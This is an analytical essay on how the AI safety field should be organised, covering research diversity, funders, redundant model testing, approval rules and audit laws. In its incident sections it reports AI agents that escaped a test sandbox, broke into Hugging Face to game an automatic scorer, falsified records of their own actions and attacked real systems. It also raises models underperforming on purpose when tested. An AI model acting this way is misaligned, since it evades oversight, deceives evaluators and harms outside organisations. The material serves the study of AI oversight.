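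Even under those conditions, secrecy is a strange remedy, since it withholds data from people who already have too little. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have some researchers persist with an unpopular theory, or require more evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. Their draft, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), went further and called reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation", a phrase that does not appear in the published abstract.

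In his review of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that difficulty is crucial and concludes that a variety of approaches helps with hard problems but does little for easy ones. He also cites laboratory experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better with less information about each other. They make the effect more believable, but they don't show that a whole research field should try to reproduce it. AI safety researchers study systems that change within months, so a delay like the ring's could make an answer useless by the time it arrived. It seems better to publish results openly and pay a few groups to continue with the less popular approach.

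### Shared political damage

In Kitcher's model, the only loss from a failed approach is the effort spent on it, but in political work one group's failure can also damage other groups that had nothing to do with it.

Anton Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025) is mainly about dividing research and advocacy among non-profit groups. Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argues that American and European groups working on AI safety policy are too much alike. They hold similar positions, organise themselves in similar ways and rarely disagree in public, so outsiders treat them as one movement and blame all of them when one makes a mistake.

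Leicht's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Some groups campaigned hard for it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Leicht says most safety organisations then suffered from the backlash. He also mentions the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group that Senator Ted Cruz portrayed as a foreign agent because of its work on American policy.

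When groups resemble each other, one group's mistake can damage them all. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten groups has a 5% chance each year of a damaging scandal or a badly judged campaign. If only the group responsible suffers, one group is damaged every two years on average. If all ten share the blame, the whole movement has a 40% chance of being damaged each year, and founding another similar group would increase the risk for the rest.

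Leicht wants groups to differ in their politics as well as in their subjects. A conservative group could work with Republicans, and another could work with trade unions worried about job losses. One group could not easily do both, because the policies that attract unions might make it look anti-technology to national security officials. If the groups were visibly separate, each could also take bigger risks. One might spend years warning about a single danger, such as cyberattacks, and become the obvious source of advice if it was right. A mistaken warning would damage only that group's credibility.

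He also objects that many safety organisations try to do every kind of policy work at once. They present expert opinion, do policy research, meet lawmakers and campaign in public. Leicht thinks these activities get in each other's way:

- **Expert consensus** depends on a reputation for neutrality. If leading scientists appear beside a campaign for a particular bill, opponents can dismiss them as campaigners. Leicht's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the evidence on climate change for governments.
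- **Policy research** has to be useful to more than one party. Its authors may also want government posts, which are harder to get after a partisan fight.
- **Public advocacy** sometimes needs to provoke. A group that throws paint to get attention will struggle to meet the politicians it has embarrassed, and a group that wants those meetings will be too polite to attract attention.

This is a stronger case for specialisation than the general point that people get better with practice. It resembles the reason for separating nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion. Leicht acknowledges, though, that some think tanks combine research with advocacy successfully, such as the libertarian Cato Institute in the United States and the left-wing Fabian Society in Britain. These think tanks supply ideas to a political side that already wants them, whereas AI safety groups mostly have no such side.

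Leicht supports his argument with examples rather than systematic evidence. He doesn't compare how groups that supported SB 1047 fared with how groups that stayed out did, so it is hard to know how far the damage spread. A commenter on the essay objected that the problem is mainly American, because few other countries are so bitterly divided. That seems partly right. The pressure to belong to a party is weaker elsewhere, but a neutral expert in any country can lose credibility by joining a campaign.

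Formal separation would not achieve much either. American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity can do, so some charities set up a sister organisation for it. This keeps the money separate, but a hostile senator is unlikely to see the two organisations as independent if they share a name and leaders. Leicht himself warns against pretending to disagree. He wants groups with really different ideas, and he thinks they should argue in public.

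### The case for fewer groups

Every organisation needs somebody to manage staff, raise money and keep accounts. If ten groups of six people each had a director and an administrator, twenty of the sixty people would be running organisations and forty would be doing research. One institute of sixty might need only ten people in those jobs, which would leave fifty researchers, a quarter more for the same payroll.

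Good managers may be harder to find than money for salaries. Someone who has done excellent research on language models may not know how to hire people, handle a dispute or persuade a donor to renew a grant. Ten groups need ten directors with these skills, and the field is young and has few experienced managers. So some of those groups will be badly run, and some good researchers will give up research to run them.

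But extra researchers are most useful where they can still add something. In the invented example, the tenth group on approach A contributed almost nothing, so a merger that freed more people to work on A would be nearly pointless. The merged institute could put 40% of its staff on B, but its director might close that programme after two disappointing years, when a separate group with its own donors might have carried on.

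Mixed messages are a more serious problem with having many advocacy groups. A lawmaker's assistant may have an afternoon to learn about a bill. If five safety groups recommend five different thresholds for which models the bill should cover, she may conclude that the experts don't know what they want. Opponents can also quote one group against another. Leicht answers that visible disagreement makes each group more credible, because nobody can then say they all repeat the same script.

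Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on timing. While politicians are still working out which problem to solve, they can learn about options they had missed from an argument among several groups. Shortly before a vote, the same argument can lead to the defeat of a bill that all the groups would have preferred to no bill. Groups can reduce this risk by agreeing on a few facts while still disagreeing about policy, which is easier if a neutral expert body has already set out the facts.

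### Founding new groups or growing old ones

These costs matter when a donor must choose between funding a new organisation and expanding an existing one. An established group already has managers, accounts, contacts in government and perhaps permission to test unreleased models. It can also pair new researchers with experienced ones. If the work resembles what the group already does well, a new organisation would spend its first year duplicating these resources.

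New groups are better when the work requires independence or a different identity. A research institute known for careful neutrality cannot start a noisy campaign without risking its reputation, and a group with progressive staff will not convince Republicans by hiring one conservative. A new group is also a cheap way to try an uncertain idea. If it fails, the donor can let it close, but a large institute's department may survive because nobody wants to dismiss its staff.

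Having more groups does not necessarily bring more variety. According to Leicht, the safety movement grew by copying successful organisations, including their methods and opinions. Growth of this kind adds the overheads of running many organisations but gives little protection against them all making the same mistake.

Fiscal sponsorship is a compromise in which an established charity provides several small projects with legal status, payroll and accounts, usually for a percentage of their income. Each project chooses its own work. The projects need fewer administrators, but each still needs a capable leader, and a scandal at the sponsor could affect all of them.

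### How large the field is, and how divided

The AI safety field is small by most standards. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that roughly 1,100 people worked on AI safety full-time, about 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other work. In a similar count in 2022, he had estimated about 400. Both totals include safety teams inside AI companies, so the number at non-profits is lower. With so few people, gaps are likely, and a handful of good managers can make a noticeable difference.

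Academic research on safety is larger and much more varied than Leicht's description of the policy groups might suggest. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work and followed references from 11 influential papers. From 2,783 results they selected 383 papers and sorted them by type of risk. The largest category was noise and outliers, which covers models that go wrong when their data are messy or unusual. The smallest, undesirable behaviour, contained the papers about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. They argue that people should therefore stop treating AI safety as another name for work on existential risk.

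The review's evidence supports this for academic papers up to November 2023, when the search ended. It is weaker evidence about non-profits, because the review left out online forums and most preprints (papers released before peer review), where much of the discussion of extreme risks takes place. The search terms also included "robust", which was bound to bring in many papers on ordinary reliability.

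A related question is whether people working on safety collaborate with those working on ethics. The two sides have long-standing complaints about each other. Ethics researchers often say that speculation about future catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide between the two fields. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 with ethics, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled a paper "pure" safety or ethics if it contained terms from only one list, and "mixed" if it contained terms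 from both. About 45% of papers were pure safety, 46% pure ethics and under 10% mixed.

They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Taken separately, safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with each other, and ethics researchers had 68.2%.

These figures need careful reading because 51% of the authors in the map had mixed records. The three percentages are almost exactly consistent if one leaves out the mixed authors or assigns each of them to a camp. The 83.1% then describes, respectively, half of the researchers or a division that many of them do not observe in their own work. It is still high. The same percentages imply that if authors had chosen partners regardless of camp, only about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one camp.

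Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the camps fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one camp to the other. This evidence is much weaker, since the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing papers with very many others. Path lengths are better evidence that the camps are separated, though only partly. Only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp could reach each other through five or fewer collaborations, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

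Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact between the fields, because people can read and use each other's work without writing a paper together. Some separation is healthy by Kitcher's reasoning, since a specialist in biased hiring software and a specialist in models that deceive their testers study different questions. Separation is harmful when one side lacks something the other already has. Roytburg and Miller point out that safety researchers' methods for examining the inside of a model could help ethics researchers trace bias. Ethics researchers have experience in consulting the people a system affects, which would help anyone trying to decide which human values a model should follow. Roytburg and Miller recommend shared tests and joint conference sessions with reviewers from both sides.

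### What funders can coordinate

The nearest thing non-profits have to a coordinator is a donor that supports many of them. The most important has been Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Leicht calls it the most notable of the very few funders that built up the AI safety policy groups. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was another until it and its charitable fund collapsed in November 2022, and groups that had relied on the fund's promises had to look for money elsewhere.

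Funders can steer a field by announcing what work they want to fund. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million in technical safety grants and listed 21 research areas that interested it. Researchers can use such a list to see where money is available, and the funder can use it to draw them towards neglected work. The funder also sees many proposals together, so it can notice when several use the same approach.

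Several funders can also issue a joint call for proposals. The UK's AI Security Institute did this in July 2025 with the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million whose partners included the Canadian institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Researchers can write one application instead of several, and the partners are less likely to accidentally fund the same work twice.

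BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, spoke to about 30 people at think tanks, policy research groups and grassroots campaigns, mainly in Britain. The resulting article, *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy*, concludes that the field needs more advocacy aimed at the public. Interviews are a sensible way for funders to find work that everyone wants done but nobody is doing. They are less good at finding work that nobody has thought of, and 30 people who know each other may have the same blind spots.

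Groups may not fill a gap even when they know about it. Each has its own staff, donors and beliefs about what matters, and few will drop a programme because a survey shows that three others run something similar. A funder can offer to pay for the change, so funders tend to coordinate groups better than meetings or shared spreadsheets do.

When one funder decides which groups can start, it can make a field uniform. Applicants learn what kind of organisation the funder likes and describe their plans to match, and before long they may change the plans themselves. Leicht blames much of the safety movement's sameness on this history, in which the same funders chose the organisations and a closely connected group of leaders chose the ideas. He does not accuse anyone of bad faith. Few other donors took AI risk seriously at the time, and he regards the movement's early growth as a remarkable success.

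Joint funding calls make the problem worse if all the partners rely on one panel. Suppose an unusual but good proposal has a 30% chance of appealing to any one funder. If five funders judge it independently, it has an 83% chance of finding a supporter, but a single joint panel may leave it with only 30%. Independent review also gives bad proposals five chances, so one with a 10% chance at each funder would have a 41% chance overall. That risk is often acceptable for research, where a failed project usually wastes only money. Funders have more reason to consult each other before backing a political campaign that could damage other groups.

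A single donor can build some independent judgment into its own decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks several advisers to rate applications. It designed the process to favour projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that all of them find merely acceptable. Another method is a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the hopeless applications and the donor picks among the rest at random. A lottery suits cases where reviewers disagree about which approach is promising, since a majority vote would tend to give all the money to the approach most of them prefer.

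Leicht hopes that more varied groups would also attract more varied donors. An organisation that calls itself an AI safety group can apply to only a few funders, but one that works on national security or employment can approach the many more who already care about those subjects. The new donors would bring their own priorities. A group that depends on trade unions will find it easier to work on job losses than on biological weapons, so general safety funders would still have to pay for work on the dangers that other donors don't prioritise.

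Funders would also have to be patient. To get six groups on A and four on B, a funder must pay four groups to pursue an approach it considers less likely to work, and keep paying through some disappointing years. Long grants help, because the researchers who take on B also risk their careers on it. But a grant should have an end date, since some theories are unpopular because they are wrong. Kitcher's other example of a stubborn minority is the handful of chemists who in the 1790s still defended phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from things as they burned. He thinks chemistry lost nothing by letting them try, but the theory was dead by 1804.

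## When several bodies run the same check

Duplicate tests of an AI model are done in the hope that one tester will notice a danger the others miss. Governments often try to save money by removing such overlaps, but the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in public administration in a 1969 paper. He borrowed the mathematician John von Neumann's result that a machine with enough spares can be more reliable than its parts. In a passage that Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) reprints, Landau adds that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" bring "geometric increases in reliability", which may keep the cost manageable.

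### What a second and third tester add

Suppose each tester misses a particular danger with probability q. If n testers work independently, they all miss it with probability q^n. With q = 0.2, one tester misses the danger 20% of the time, two both miss it 4% of the time, and three all miss it 0.8% of the time. Three testers together are therefore 25 times less likely to miss the danger than one, and it would be very hard to improve a single tester that much.

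The sum works only if the testers' mistakes are unrelated, and in practice common-cause failures are likely. If a share β of each tester's misses comes from a fault that they all have in common, the chance that everyone misses the danger is about

βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

The term βq is the chance that the shared fault makes all the testers fail at once, and the other term is the chance that their separate mistakes coincide. With β = 0.3, q = 0.2 and n = 3, the total is 0.06 + 0.14^3, or about 0.063, which is nearly eight times the figure for independent testers.

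| Testers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 30% of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.060 |

When 30% of misses have a shared cause, adding testers can't bring the joint miss rate below 6%. Two testers would do better, at about 5.2%, if only 10% of their misses had a shared cause. So once there are two or three testers, spending money on making them more different from each other usually makes more sense than hiring another.

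Engineers have met this problem in physical systems. According to Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), some programme managers believe that adding a spare component halves the chance of failure, but this holds only if the components fail independently, and they rarely do. A spare usually still helps. Identical spares are the cheapest because nobody has to design them again, but they all share any design error. AI tests are similar, since rerunning an existing benchmark costs much less than writing a new one.

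### What AI testers have in common

Testers from separate organisations can still depend on the same things:

- Funders: groups that rely on one donor may all neglect a danger that the donor considers unlikely.
- Benchmarks: ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, turned out to include some tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. Any tester who counted a failure on those tasks as a sign of weakness would underestimate the model.
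- Contractors: one firm may build the test environment for several developers.
- Access: the developer decides which version of a model outsiders may examine, for how long, and with which records. If it gives them all a weaker version, they will all underestimate the model it releases.
- Analysis tools: testers increasingly use AI models to read results that are too long for people to read, and two teams that use the same model for this may overlook the same things.

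The bodies also all test the same model. If it could recognise a test and did badly on purpose, it might mislead them all, even if their staff and funding were entirely separate.

Nobody seems to have measured β for AI testing, and the 30% above is only an illustration. A government could estimate it by giving three testers a model with 100 planted faults. If each tester finds about 80, independent testers should all miss the same fault only about once. If all three miss the same six, they probably have a blind spot in common, and those six faults would help to identify it. (Some of the overlap might arise simply because a few faults are harder to find. That would still be a warning against relying on the testers to cover for each other.)

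### How people respond to extra checks

The formulas treat q as fixed, but people may behave differently when they know others are checking too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the plants less secure. His reasons were common-cause failure; "social shirking", where each guard relaxes because colleagues are on watch; and "overcompensation", where the people in charge take more risks because they feel better protected.

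Shirking alone is unlikely to cancel the benefit of extra testers. If three testers each became twice as careless, their chance of missing a danger, q, would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. All three would then miss a given danger 6.4% of the time if their misses were independent, and about 14% of the time if 30% of their misses had a shared cause. Both figures are lower than the 20% for one careful tester. The three would do worse than that tester only if each missed more than half of all dangers.

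Overcompensation can do more damage. Suppose 2% of the models a developer submits to a single tester are dangerous. The tester misses a fifth of these, so the developer releases a dangerous model in 0.4% of cases. With three testers, the developer feels safer and submits riskier models, of which 10% are dangerous. If the testers' misses are independent, dangerous releases still fall to 0.08%. If 30% of the misses have a shared cause, dangerous releases rise to about 0.63%, which is worse than with one tester.

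The evidence for Sagan's warnings is mixed. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, suggested other ways a larger force might backfire, for example if guards stopped feeling like valued members of a team. He cited interviews and other evidence that such effects had occurred at some American plants after regulators ordered more security. But he also pointed out that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that extra guards bring no substantial benefit. The same conclusion seems right for AI testers.

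A testing programme can make shirking harder by having each tester submit its findings before it sees anyone else's. If the programme then publishes which tester found what, a tester that relied on the others will have few findings to show.

### Whose approval should count

When testers disagree, somebody has to decide what happens to the model. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied this kind of problem in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, using organisations that accept or reject projects. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough.

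An earlier paper, Sah and Stiglitz's *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), gives the algebra for two deciders. If each decider approves a project with probability p, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p^2 and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p), which is larger unless p is 0 or 1. So a polyarchy accepts more bad projects, and a hierarchy rejects more good ones. Which is better depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm they do.

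Suppose three independent bodies each have a 0.1 probability of wrongly passing a dangerous AI model. If all three must approve a release, a dangerous model gets through with probability 0.1^3, or 0.001. If one approval is enough, it gets through unless all three catch it, so the probability is 1 − 0.9^3, or 0.271.

Requiring all three bodies to approve a model also blocks more safe models. If each body wrongly fails a safe model with probability 0.1, this rule blocks 27.1% of safe models, while accepting any one approval blocks only 0.1%.

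| Rule | Dangerous model released | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| All three must approve | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Two of three must approve | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Any one approval is enough | 0.271 | 0.001 |

A majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single body does. Whether it is strict enough depends on the stakes. If 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, requiring all three bodies to approve a release would prevent 0.135 more dangerous releases per 100 models than a majority rule would, but it would also wrongly block about 23 more safe models. The stricter rule is therefore worth having only if one dangerous release is worse than blocking about 170 safe models. That could easily be true of a model that helps people make biological weapons, but it is unlikely to be true of a chatbot that sometimes gives bad tax advice.

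Blocking or delaying a safe model deprives people of its benefits, which may include better security software or medical research. Suppose three bodies check each model, and each body usually takes two weeks but has a one in five chance of needing six. If they work at the same time and all three must agree, almost half of the models will wait six weeks (1 − 0.8^3 = 0.488). If they work one after another, even the quickest approval takes six weeks.

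More evaluation also costs money. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), the economists Sah and Stiglitz work out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given the cost of each evaluation. AI regulators could reduce the cost by making a single failed test trigger a closer examination rather than a ban. This would keep most of the protection of the strictest rule and wrongly block fewer safe models, provided the second examination was better than the first.

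Common-cause failure also weakens the strict rule. If the three bodies share 30% of their misses, the chance that they all pass a dangerous model is about 0.03 rather than 0.001.

Few governments have chosen any of these rules for frontier models. The American testing body, for instance, cannot block a release. If a developer can commission several tests and publish only the best result, one approval is enough in practice. One country's approval is also enough when a developer publishes a model's weights, because people everywhere can then copy the model, no matter how many other countries have refused. Countries have more control over a model that runs only on the developer's computers, because each can ban its sale at home.

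### Three accounts of one break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym without the safeguards it uses in public products. The agents (copies of the models that worked through the tasks on their own) escaped their sealed test environment. Hugging Face published an account of the incident on 29 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a second, and two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a third. METR and Redwood worked as one team and wrote one report, so they count as one check.

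Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own server records and worked out that AI agents were responsible for the breach, but at first it did not know which model powered them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI could see much more, and its technical report covers events from May to July, including the agents' intrusions into the company's own systems. The report also describes warnings that staff had not fully understood. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several such warnings. However, Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that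 OpenAI's report omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents.

METR and Redwood covered less but looked more closely at how the agents behaved. Their three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on the week from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards, the full extent of the damage and the quality of the company's own investigation.

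The best confirmation came from comparing OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's, because a single fault was unlikely to have corrupted both in the same way. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in on its own systems, and that it had come across OpenAI's systems while investigating.

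The two August reports agree that the agents used an unauthorised message board, that an internal research model did most of the work, and that tasks with no proper solution helped push the agents towards cheating. Their agreement is weaker evidence because both relied on OpenAI's records and OpenAI had also drawn on the outside team's findings. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

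The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, much as Fortune (2026) had reported in July. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. The accounts overlap, since OpenAI also describes attempts to trick the scorer, and some agents were looking for solutions. But the difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would help against theft but not against agents that can already produce the answers and are trying to deceive the scorer. The outside team's account seems better supported on this point, because it explains why the agents continued the attack when they no longer needed the answers.

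The outside team also showed how much depends on the developer's choice of data. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were complete, the researchers randomly sampled the agents' messages and tried to identify who had written them. They could trace only 3 of the 15 messages that concerned the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a fuller set, which let the team connect 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent. The team did not learn until this last visit that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They eventually found this in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious experiments.

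A second team reading the original 285 transcripts would have had the same gap. Sampling the messages was more useful because it showed the researchers what was missing.

They had less protection against errors in their main tool. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These copies made mistakes and often sided with the agents whose transcripts they were reading. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies, but they were not confident that they would have caught one. A different developer's model might have made different mistakes. OpenAI would probably not have sent its secrets to a competitor, but the team could perhaps have run an open-weight model on OpenAI's computers.

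OpenAI had also invited the team, set the dates it could investigate and reserved the right to remove non-public information from its report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the work. The researchers admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. METR has proposed broader investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to a model's training. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

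### One contractor, several developers

Another set of incidents that summer is a clearer case of common-cause failure. Irregular, a security firm, runs cyber tests for clients including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In these tests, the models were supposed to attack practice targets with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet, and the models attacked real computer systems.

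Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. OpenAI reported on 4 August that a model had attacked a real website with the same name as its practice target, and Meta reported a case of its own on 6 August. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all three disclosures to a single test scenario and states that the firm fixed the problem before the first disclosure.

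The Next Web (2026) called the incidents "a single point of failure" in the testing of frontier models. That fairly describes the Irregular cases, but the article also includes the Hugging Face break-in, which had a different cause. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) points out that Irregular did not run that test. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported harmful behaviour in one of its own tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Replacing Irregular would therefore not have prevented every incident of this kind.

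A shared contractor also doesn't necessarily cause more failures overall. Suppose any test environment has a 5% chance each year of being open to the internet by mistake. If three developers each built their own, there would be a 14% chance that at least one was open, but only about a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three were. If they all used the same environment, both chances would be 5%. Sharing makes failures rarer, but each one affects all three developers, and one repair fixes it for all of them. A specialist firm may also make fewer mistakes than each developer would on its own.

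But a contractor's clients may not be able to tell how far a fault has spread. When a journalist asked Irregular whether other clients had had the same problem, a spokesperson declined to give details because the investigation was continuing, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. After the firm posted its explanation, a critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

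Developers could keep the benefits of a specialist contractor and still add an independent check. Their own staff could confirm before each test that the environment has no internet connection, using equipment the contractor did not set up. This would cost far less than hiring a second contractor and would address the fault all three developers had in common.

One organisation's discovery can prompt another to look, as when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search for incidents of its own. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three cases. In August, its staff were assembling transcripts for outside review by METR when they noticed that the search had missed a set of runs with internet access. METR had not yet examined the material. Anthropic later reported that the missed runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

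## When developers choose who checks them

OpenAI invited the researchers who investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and it set the limits of their work. Irregular's clients likewise chose Irregular to test their models. Under several new laws, developers would still hire private overseers, but the state would decide who is qualified to be one.

### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the theory behind these laws in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their scheme has four steps:

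1. The government decides what regulation must achieve, such as a limit on how often commercial drones crash.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods would achieve this.
3. Every company the scheme covers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it chooses which one.
4. The government audits the private regulators and takes away the licence of any whose methods fail.

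This differs from self-regulation because the government sets the goal and companies cannot opt out. The private regulators work out the detailed rules and tests, and they compete for clients.

Supporters mainly expect private regulators to be faster and more expert than public agencies. A private regulator could add a test soon after somebody discovers a new way to attack a model, whereas a public agency might need months of consultation to change a rule. Private firms can also pay experts more than governments can, and Clark and Hadfield hope that a market would attract money and talent to the problem. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar case for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the idea, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world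 outcomes."

That accountability requires outcomes the government can observe. The government can count drone crashes, but catastrophes are too rare to reveal which verifiers are careless. Suppose a strict verifier's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a lenient verifier's clients have a 1% chance. The lenient verifier would still have a 95% chance of a clean record after five years. The government would have to judge the verifiers' methods instead, which would require many of the experts it had hoped to do without. In their later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark accept that the approach will not work in all circumstances.

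### What the new laws leave to the developer

California's Governor Newsom signed two related bills on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for approving them by January 2028, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers don't have to hire a verifier, but those that do can choose which one and pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law doesn't stop a developer from replacing a verifier it dislikes. The agency can withdraw its approval for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity, among other things.

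A developer that hires a verifier gets a modest legal benefit. If somebody sues over harm from its model, the court can consider the audit but need not treat it as decisive. An early version of the bill offered much more, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to get certified and to look for a lenient verifier.

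The second bill, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check the controls that state law requires for AI systems. From 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell these audits. They must not have interests that would impair their independence, and they must not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The official summary of the final version, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mentions only the ban during the audit, so auditors can apparently apply to the client as soon as the audit is over.

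In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement, part of SB 315, starts in January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The developer hires the auditor, who must have no financial interest in the company, and publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a guide by the software vendor Carahsoft. Developers must hire a third party "on an annual basis" (DLA Piper, 2026), so a developer may be able to replace an auditor it dislikes the next year.

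According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure compliance. The law mainly requires the developer to follow its own published safety framework, so to some extent the company writes the standard as well as choosing the auditor. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

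The **FRONTIER Act**, a bill in Congress, comes closest to a regulatory market. It would require developers that meet certain revenue and spending thresholds to have a yearly audit similar to the one in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor would check whether a company follows its safety framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

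The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains several protections against a timid or careless verifier:

- The verifier must report at least every six months, and its report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes to a finished report before officials see it.
- The government can order an extra assessment at any time to check the verifier's findings.
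- If models that the verifier has approved turn out not to be safe enough, it loses its licence unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.
- A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The developer still selects the verifier, and the bill's verification section has no rule on dismissal. The section also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. This may help to attract firms, since one claim could bankrupt them, but it removes a reason to be careful. The standard is also vague. A model is safe enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do.

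The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that he hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again.

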